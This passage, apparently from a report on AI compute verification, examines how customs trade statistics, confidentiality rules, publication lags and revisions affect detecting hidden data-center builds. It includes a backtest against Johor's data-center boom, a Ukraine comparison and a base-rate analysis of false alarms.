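Figures for large transformers and turbines are more exposed to suppression than those for most goods because so few companies trade them in any one month. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, national offices most often apply two tests. A company can usually have a figure suppressed if fewer than three companies contribute to it, or if the company accounts for a dominant share of it, such as 75 percent. In the British example, only two companies imported transformers that month and the builder's share was 80 percent, so the builder would qualify under both tests.

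The builder might still fail to get a full-year figure withheld. If 20 buyers imported $200 million of large transformers into the country that year, the builder's $6 million would be 3 percent of the total. It would have a case only for withholding a narrower figure, such as imports from South Korea, and only if few others bought there. A single purchase stands out most in a small country that imports three or four transformers a year, but the buyer can also most easily have the figure withheld there.

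*Regulation (EU) 2019/2152 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) requires all member states to use the passive system, in which figures are withheld only if an importer or exporter asks and the national office agrees. According to Eurostat, the withheld trade still counts toward the country's total and, where possible, toward the correct two-digit chapter. If the chapter figure would also reveal the company, statisticians may move the trade to chapter 99, a residual category.

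In the United States, by contrast, the Census Bureau sometimes merges several product codes if one of them would disclose a single firm's worldwide transactions, according to its *Guide to the U.S. International Trade Statistical Program*. A lone transformer from Croatia would not meet that condition if other firms imported under the same code from elsewhere. If the bureau merged the three US size bands above 10 MVA, an analyst would still see three transformers from South Korea but could not bound their capacity as tightly. A company's request to keep its name off ship manifests does not affect these totals.

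In the best-known American case, the U.S. Census Bureau has combined exports of many aircraft products into one class, "civilian aircraft, engines, equipment and parts", since the figures for January 2009, according to its *Information on the Collection and Publication of Trade Statistics*. If an American dealer sold retired airliner engines to a foreign builder for conversion into generators, the US figures would probably count them only in this class. The buyer's country might still record them separately, as turbojets.

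### When a partner's figures fill the gap

A trading partner's record can replace a withheld one if the partner compiles it independently and hasn't withheld it too. If HMRC suppressed its figures for British imports of large transformers, South Korea's export data could still show three units shipped to Britain, subject to the usual mirror corrections. The British importer's request for suppression binds only HMRC. To keep the shipment out of both countries' published figures, the Korean manufacturer would have to get its own exports withheld as well, if Korean rules allow that.

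Other exporters do allow it. *About Statistical Confidentiality*, a notice from Taiwan's customs service, describes the same passive system with a public list. Taiwan withholds the whole figure for the product and country concerned, including the trade of companies that did not request confidentiality.

Inside the EU, a trading partner's figures are now much less useful. Under the 2019 regulation, if Germany grants confidentiality to a transformer exporter, the importing state still receives the true figures but must respect the German decision when it publishes its own. Finnish Customs' *Confidentiality of data* explains that since the start of 2026 Finland has compiled its figures for imports from EU countries from those countries' export data. Finland now withholds more import codes because it has to apply every partner's suppressions. Comparing German exports with Finnish imports would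 also reveal fewer mistakes, since both figures now come from the German record.

The United States and Canada have had a similar arrangement since 1987, in which each uses the other's import statistics as its own export statistics. If an American importer gives a Canadian transformer the wrong code, both countries publish the same error, and comparing their figures shows no gap.

### From the dock to the annual revision

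American trade figures follow a regular timetable. Imports are counted in the month customs releases the goods, not the month the ship arrives. The Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish the full trade report about five weeks after that month ends, and the detailed product tables come out the same day.

A faster "advance" report exists, but its categories are too broad to reveal a single cluster's equipment. The figures for October 2026 came out on November 27. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Trump, the trade deficit and AI*, reports that imports rose by $21.2 billion in October and that capital goods, which include computers and semiconductors, made up 64 percent of the increase. The cluster's $6 million of main transformers would be 0.04 percent of the rise in capital goods.

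If a transformer's declaration arrives late, the Census Bureau counts the transformer in a later month. It corrects the product and country detail only once a year. The revision in 2009 was due on June 10, and later ones have usually come around June. A transformer that customs released in January and recorded under the wrong country could therefore stay listed under that country for about 17 months.

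Storage can delay the record too. American "general imports" include goods as soon as they enter a customs warehouse or a foreign trade zone, while "imports for consumption" include them only when they leave. General imports are therefore the better series for early signs. The EU's figures work more like imports for consumption, so a transformer can sit in a European customs warehouse without appearing in them.

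### The shutdown of autumn 2025

The US government was shut down from October 1 to November 12, 2025. Customs officers kept processing cargo, so trade records were still collected, but statisticians couldn't publish them during the shutdown.

| Month of import | Planned release | Actual release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | October 7 | November 19 | 43 days |
| September 2025 | November 4 | December 11 | 37 days |
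| October 2025 | December 4 | January 8, 2026 | 35 days |

On November 18, the latest month with detailed trade figures was still July, which had ended 110 days earlier. The backlog continued after the shutdown ended, and the October figures were five weeks late even though the government had reopened three weeks before they were due.

Foreign statistical offices kept publishing, so an analyst could have followed South Korean or Mexican exports to the United States in the meantime. Canada was the exception, because its figures for exports to the United States come from the missing American data.

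### Corrections years later

Published figures can also stay wrong for years. On August 9, 2019, HMRC corrected its figures for 2011 to 2017 after finding that companies had submitted incorrect declarations. According to *Unscheduled corrections to overseas trade statistics for 2011 to 2017* (2019), HMRC added about £1.4 billion to six years of natural gas imports from outside the EU and moved £2.3 billion of car imports over five years from one code to another.

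The affected codes include some that matter for a data center, such as those for low-voltage switchboards and two classes of large diesel generating sets, 750 to 2,000 kVA and above 2,000 kVA. The cluster's 3.1 MVA generators belong in the larger class. For generator exports to non-EU countries in 2016, HMRC's correction reduced the chapter total by only £4,400, but it also moved trade within the chapter by an amount the summary doesn't give. Anyone using those exports to count another country's large generators would have had faulty figures for more than two and a half years.

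Weight figures can also be revised. HMRC cut the recorded weight of apples from the EU in 2017 by 145 million kilograms and left their value unchanged. This is another reason to compare weight-based estimates of transformer capacity with value-based ones.

### How much warning is left

How much these delays matter depends on how long a builder takes to switch the equipment on. Suppose a South Korean factory receives an order for a main transformer in February 2023. It builds the transformer in the first half of 2025 and ships it in mid-July, and US customs releases it on August 15. The builder moves it to the site, refits the parts that traveled separately, fills it with oil and tests it. A hurried builder might energize it three months after its release, on November 15, 2025, and a slower one twelve months after, on August 15, 2026.

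The warning time is the time between landing and power-on, minus the rest of the import month and the publication delay. A negative number in the table means the figure is published after the power is on. The EU rows assume the same transformer arrives in an EU country on the same day.

| Case | First correct figure | Power-on after 3 months | Power-on after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, normal timetable | October 7 | 39 days | 312 days |
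| United States, after the shutdown | November 19 | −4 days | 269 days |
| United States, declaration one month late, no shutdown | November 4 | 11 days | 284 days |
| United States, wrong country until the annual revision | June 10, 2026 | −207 days | 66 days |
| EU import from outside the EU | about October 16 | 30 days | 303 days |
| EU import from another member state | about November 15 | 0 days | 273 days |

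The EU dates are based on Eurostat's timetable, which has it publishing about 46 days after the month ends. Member states have up to 70 days to send detailed figures for trade with each other, so the first release may not include them. HMRC normally publishes Britain's figures about six weeks after the month ends, close to the EU's delay for imports from outside the bloc.

The length of warning also depends on the day of the month a transformer arrives. With a three-month gap and the normal US timetable, it is 25 days for an arrival on August 1 and 54 days for one on August 31.

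A trading partner's export figures could give earlier warning. The transformer left South Korea in July, so if Korea published its July exports in early September, an analyst would see the sale about a month before the import appeared in American figures. The factory's order book would have shown the sale in February 2023, 33 months before the earlier power-on date.

If the equipment lands twelve months before power-on, the analyst has about nine months to look for the site, even with the delay from the shutdown. If it lands three months before, the analyst has 39 days to notice the row in the trade data, rule out power companies, find the port and search satellite images. That may not be enough time for the better test, which looks for a rise in transformers, generators and chillers together. If the chillers land on September 15, a month after the transformer, their figures are due on November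 4, 11 days before power-on.

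## Johor's data centers as a test of trade signals against known builds

The warning times for the Korean transformer assume that an analyst recognizes its row in the trade data as a sign of a data center. A backtest, which runs a detection method on past data where the answer is already known, would show how often that happens. Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, is a good place to try one because it went from almost no data centers in 2020 to about a gigawatt of them by mid-2026, and consultants published counts along the way.

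Several proposals assume that purchases would reveal a site. Wasil and colleagues propose searching customs data, and Baker and colleagues think suppliers' public statements and private documents could help reveal hidden data centers. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests monitoring purchases of the equipment used to build and run data centers. None of the three tests the idea on known builds, and nobody seems to have published such a test. The comparison below is therefore an original calculation, which uses published trade figures, the equipment list of the 100-megawatt cluster, and illustrative equipment prices.

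### How fast Johor grew

Singapore banned large new data centers from 2019 to 2022, and developers went to neighboring Johor, in Malaysia. *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), from AMRO, a body that monitors East and Southeast Asian economies, puts Johor's capacity at almost zero in 2020 and 396.9 megawatts across 12 sites in 2024. Fortune (2025) puts it at over 1,500 megawatts in 2024, up from 10 megawatts in 2021. Fortune's 2024 figure probably includes sites still under construction, since AMRO puts all of Malaysia at only 860 to 1,000 megawatts at the end of 2025.

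Later counts also disagree. *Malaysia's data centre capacity to double to 2,055MW by 2026* (Ong, 2026) reports that the property firm JLL counted 850 megawatts of completed capacity in Johor Bahru, the state capital. *Johor leads Apac data centre boom as Malaysia tops construction* (Yaacob, 2026) reports that the consultancy Cushman & Wakefield counted 1,110 megawatts operating in Johor in the first half of 2026.

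| Date | Capacity in operation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | almost none | AMRO |
| 2021 | about 10 MW | Fortune |
| 2024 | 397 MW | AMRO |
| April 2026 | 850 MW (Johor Bahru) | Ong |
| First half of 2026 | 1,110 MW | Yaacob |

Headlines often give far higher capacity figures because they include plans. DC Byte's *Johor* counts 6,521 megawatts of live, under-construction, committed and early-stage capacity, and TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* (2026) cites a pipeline of 8,542 megawatts. An analyst who tested import data against either figure would expect to find imports of thousands of transformers that nobody had ordered yet.

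Individual sites have better dates. Epoch AI tracks a campus at Nusajaya by the developer DayOne, where land clearing began in June 2023. The first two buildings were running at 50 megawatts by the end of 2024. The campus had reached 240 megawatts by January 2026 and 473 megawatts by July.

By February 2024, DC Byte's *Data Centres in Johor* (2024) had publicly charted the state's live and planned capacity for every year since 2019. A signal in the import data would have had to appear before then to reveal the construction earlier than public sources did.

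### What 397 megawatts should have added to imports

If AMRO's figure for 2024 refers to server power, Johor had the equivalent of about four of the 100-megawatt clusters that year. The table scales up the cluster's equipment to match and spreads the purchases evenly over 2021 to 2024. The assumed prices are $2 million for a main transformer, $50,000 for a unit transformer, $1 million for a diesel generator and $500,000 for a chiller.

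| Equipment | Number | Total cost | Cost per year | Malaysia's yearly imports before the boom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main transformers (8504.23) | 12 | $24 million | $6 million | $50 million (2019) |
| Unit transformers, dry (8504.34) | 286 | $14 million | $3.6 million | $58 million (2019) |
| Diesel generators (8502.13) | 238 | $238 million | $60 million | $53 million (average, 2015–2019) |
| Chillers (usually 8418.69) | 119 | $60 million | $15 million | n/a |

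The main transformers would probably have gone unnoticed. According to *Malaysia - Import of Liquid Dielectric Transformers*, imports above 10 MVA fell from $69.5 million in 2015 to $49.8 million in 2019, a drop more than three times the $6 million a year for Johor's main transformers. The unit transformers seem no easier to detect. They come to 6 percent of the 2019 imports in the dry-transformer table or, if the builders chose liquid-filled units, 12 percent of the $30.8 million listed for those in a companion table.

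Diesel generators are much more promising. *Malaysia - Import of Diesel Generating Sets* reports yearly imports of between $36 million and $88 million for sets above 375 kVA, with a standard deviation of about $21 million. Johor's purchases would have more than doubled imports in an average year, an increase of 2.9 standard deviations. This result depends heavily on the price per generator, because the increase falls below two standard deviations if each costs less than about $700,000.

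The signal should have grown since. Going from 397 megawatts to between 850 and 1,110 in about a year and a half would take roughly 270 to 430 more generators, worth $180 million to $285 million a year, or three to five times the old average. If imports under 8502.13 did not rise several-fold in 2025, either the sites have far fewer generators than the cluster or their owners bought them in Malaysia.

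Anyone with the monthly figures could check this. CEIC's *Malaysia Imports* has series by six-digit code from January 2000. The comparison here has six-digit figures only for 2015 to 2019 and relies on much broader headings for later years.

### What Malaysia's imports did

World's Top Exports' *Malaysia's Top 10 Imports* compiles 2025 figures from the International Trade Centre, a UN agency. The codes in the table are the most likely match for its descriptions, and the 2024 values for individual headings are calculated from its growth rates.

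| Imports | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All goods | $300.1 billion | $340.3 billion | 13.4% |
| Transformers, converters and inductors (8504) | $2.2 billion | $2.6 billion | 16.2% |
| Switchgear and control panels (8537) | $1.3 billion | $1.8 billion | 41.6% |
| Wire and cable (8544) | $1.6 billion | $2.7 billion | 68.5% |
| Temperature-changing machinery, including CDUs (8419) | $0.85 billion | $0.91 billion | 7.7% |
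| Jet engines and gas turbines (8411) | $2.2 billion | $3.5 billion | 62.2% |
| Computers (8471) | $10.2 billion | $18.3 billion | 78.8% |

The transformer heading barely outpaced imports as a whole. It had also risen slowly before that, by about 8 percent a year between 2022, when OEC puts it at $1.9 billion, and 2024. In October 2024, while construction was under way across Johor, imports under the heading were only 1.3 percent higher than a year earlier. Purchases from China grew a little faster. Trading Economics' *Malaysia Imports from China of Electrical, electronic equipment* gives $989 million for 2022, and a later edition gives $1.19 billion for 2024, a rise of 20 percent.

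The heading is too broad to track data center construction. The three classes of larger transformers came to about $138 million in 2019, a small fraction of the $1.9 billion imported under the whole heading in 2022. Much of the rest must be chargers, power supplies and small components for Malaysia's electronics factories. The country also exported $1.86 billion under the heading in 2022, almost as much as it imported.

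All of Johor's transformers up to 2024 would have cost about $38 million. The converters between the batteries and the servers fall under the same customs heading and, at an illustrative $200 per kilowatt, add about $80 million. Even if all this equipment had arrived in 2023 and 2024, it would account for only about a third of the $340 million rise since 2022.

Imports of switchgear panels increased more clearly. New chip factories don't seem to be the main reason, since imports of chipmaking machinery grew by only 3.4 percent. Data centers are a plausible cause, along with power-grid work and ordinary factories. The jump under 8411 is more likely to have come from airlines than from power stations, because imports of aircraft and spacecraft rose by 50 percent in the same year.

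Computers stand out most among the imports. At $30,000 per H100, the extra $8 billion would buy enough H100s to fill about 350 megawatts of data center capacity, and AMRO's figures imply that Malaysia added 355 to 495 megawatts between its 2024 count and the end of 2025. The assumptions are too rough to justify such a close match. Many of Johor's servers are not H100 machines, and AMRO notes that Wiwynn and Supermicro make server racks in Malaysia, so some of the computers and parts may have been exported again.

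Local production probably doesn't explain the weak signal from electrical equipment. AMRO finds that Malaysian data centers import most of their equipment, including generators and uninterruptible power supplies, and that Malaysia captures only about 30 percent of the value added from their capital spending, mostly in construction. Its examples of imported equipment don't include large transformers or chillers, though, so Malaysian factories may have supplied some of those.

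Even if the 16 percent rise in 2025 counts as a signal, it came too late to be an early warning. Nobody could have seen the full-year figure before January 2026, about a year after DayOne's first buildings were running and nearly two years after DC Byte's chart. Some databases are slower. In July 2026, the latest year in the World Bank's *Malaysia Trade Indicators* was still 2023.

### Rules to fix before looking

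An analyst with enough trade series to choose from can always find one that seems to have predicted Johor's data centers. Malaysia's imports of capital goods rose by 32.5 percent in 2022, according to the *Annual Report 2022* of MATRADE, the country's trade promotion agency. That looks like a warning two years ahead, but the rise was only slightly larger than the 31 percent increase in Malaysia's total imports that year.

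Capital goods imports jumped again later. Malaysia's national statistics department, DOSM, reports that they rose 41.5 percent year on year in December 2024 (*Malaysia External Trade Statistics*) and 45.9 percent in January 2025, to RM20.0 billion. Johor was importing servers by then, but one month's aircraft deliveries can also move the total. CEIC puts imports of large aircraft at RM1.7 billion in February 2025 and RM0.55 billion in March.

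CEIC's series for circuit breakers below 72.5 kilovolts reached a record RM31.7 million in September 2022, four times its monthly median since 2000 and nine months before the land clearing at Nusajaya. It fell from RM22.6 million in February 2025 to half that in March. A single month's orders for an ordinary grid project would look the same as the 2022 record, so the record is not enough to identify an early sign of Johor's data centers.

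A fair backtest removes this freedom by settling the rules before anyone looks at the results:

1. Choose the codes. For main transformers in Malaysia, the best choice is the national line for units above 30 MVA, since HSCIQ's *Malaysia Non-Tariff Taxes Quick Reference* shows divisions of 8504.23 at 15, 20 and 30 MVA. Add the codes for unit transformers, large diesel generators and chillers.
2. Choose the baseline and the threshold. One possible rule raises an alarm when at least two of the four lines exceed their previous five-year average by two standard deviations within the same 12 months.
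3. For each date in the test, use only the figures available on that date. This means allowing for publication lags and using the original numbers, not later corrections.
4. Define a success. A hit might be an alarm in the 24 months before a site of 100 megawatts or more switches on. A site without such an alarm is a miss, and an alarm without such a site is a false alarm.
5. Measure the lead time from the day the figures came out to the day the site switched on, and separately to the day its owner announced it.

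The test also needs countries where nobody built anything large, because Johor alone can't show how often the rule raises false alarms. Malaysia's imports of large diesel generator sets rose from $38 million in 2016 to $88 million in 2017, when Johor had almost no data centers, and fell back to $36 million the next year. A rule that flagged any doubling would have raised a false alarm in 2017, in the most promising of the four lines.

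### Ukraine's transformer imports

Ukraine imported $1.28 billion of transformers, inductors and chokes between January and October 2026, 46.3 percent more than in the same months of 2025, according to Interfax-Ukraine (2026). Imports had already grown by 88 percent in 2025. At the cluster's prices, the increase in the first ten months of 2026 alone would be enough to buy the main transformers for about 67 100-megawatt clusters.

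Interfax-Ukraine gives no cause for the rise, but the obvious one is the war, not secret data center construction. Russia has repeatedly attacked Ukraine's power stations and substations since 2022, and the country has to replace damaged transformers and get through blackouts. In May 2026 the European Business Association asked Ukraine's energy minister to temporarily exempt certain power transformers from import duties and value-added tax, which also suggests that the need came from the grid.

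The product group is almost certainly heading 8504, which barely changed in Malaysia. It includes substation transformers, but also inverters, battery chargers and backup power units for homes and shops. China supplied nearly 87 percent of Ukraine's imports in the group. That would be consistent with small electronic equipment making up a large share of them, though China also makes many large transformers.

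Judging by these two countries, the heading looks nearly useless as an alarm. A 40 percent growth threshold would have flagged Ukraine in both years but missed Malaysia in 2025, during one of the world's fastest data-center booms. A 15 percent threshold would catch Malaysia, but a busy year in electronics or grid repair could trigger it in any country.

Looking at several lines together would help less than usual here, because blackouts also make people buy diesel generators. Chillers might separate the two cases, since a damaged grid creates little demand for new cooling plant. An analyst could explain Ukraine's rise from the news alone. But a storm, a substation fire or a quiet program to replace old equipment in a less-watched country could produce a similar but smaller rise, with no headlines to explain it.

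### When most alarms are false

A detection rule can do well in a backtest and still mislead its users, because hidden builds are rare. Suppose analysts watch 100 countries for ten years, and five of those 1,000 country-years contain a hidden build large enough to detect. Suppose also that their rule catches 90 percent of hidden builds and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of the other country-years.

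It then catches 4.5 of the five on average, and raises about 50 false alarms among the other 995. Only 8 percent of the alarms are real, even though the rule gives the right answer in 95 percent of country-years. (A rule that never raised an alarm would be right in 99.5 percent of them.) In general,

*share of alarms that are real = d × h / (d × h + f × (1 − h))*

where *h* is the share of country-years with a hidden build, *d* is the chance of detecting one, and *f* is the false-alarm rate. For half the alarms to be real, *f* would have to fall to about 0.45 percent, or one false alarm in some 220 country-years.

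A second check can considerably raise the share of alarms that are real if its errors differ from those of the first. With the same rates and fully independent errors, it would leave about four real alarms and 2.5 false ones, so 62 percent would be real. But if the second check is another import line that rises in the same construction booms, it might repeat half of the false alarms, and only 14 percent would be real. Satellite images of building sites should therefore be a better second check than another import line from the same customs office.

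Even when trade data correctly signal undeclared compute, investigators still have to find the site, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that worldwide counts of data centers probably miss company-owned and Chinese sites. In Malaysia, investigators would have had to rule out 54 known data centers in 2024. In 2026, they could not have found an extra 100-megawatt site by subtracting known capacity, because the two counts of Johor's running capacity that year differ by 260 megawatts, though they cover slightly different areas and dates.

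### Owners with nothing to hide

The share of Johor's data centers that trade data could detect would also overstate how well the method finds hidden builds. Johor's developers wanted at least the government and possible tenants to notice them. AMRO describes tax allowances for data-center investors and case-by-case exemptions from import duties, which give owners good reason to declare equipment carefully. Developers also had to apply for planning permission and a power supply. By December 2024, data-center applications for power totaled more than 11,000 megawatts, about 40 percent of Peninsular Malaysia's generating capacity.

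If a secretive owner's precautions, such as spreading out purchases or renting generators, halved the detection rate in the earlier example from 90 to 45 percent, the share of alarms that were real would fall from 8 to 4 percent, because ordinary buyers would still trigger as many false alarms as before.

A smaller bias in the other direction can make the measured false-alarm rate slightly too high. A backtest counts an alarm as false when no known site explains it, but some of those alarms might come from undiscovered builds. If hidden builds are as rare as in the example, this would hardly change the result.

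Known sites also become a poorer guide as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, a cluster built in three years would need only about 24 megawatts to match today's 100-megawatt cluster. One 80 MVA main transformer could supply that with capacity left over, not counting spares. A threshold based on Johor's first campuses could miss such a cluster even if its owner did nothing to hide it.

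Sites that were secret when their owners bought the equipment but later became public would make a fairer test. Bhutan's bitcoin mines are the closest example, and import figures showed the build before reporters found it. But Bhutan is well known largely because those figures rose so much. A researcher would need to start from a list of once-secret sites compiled without trade data, such as military computing centers or mines found in police raids, and count how many the rule would have detected.
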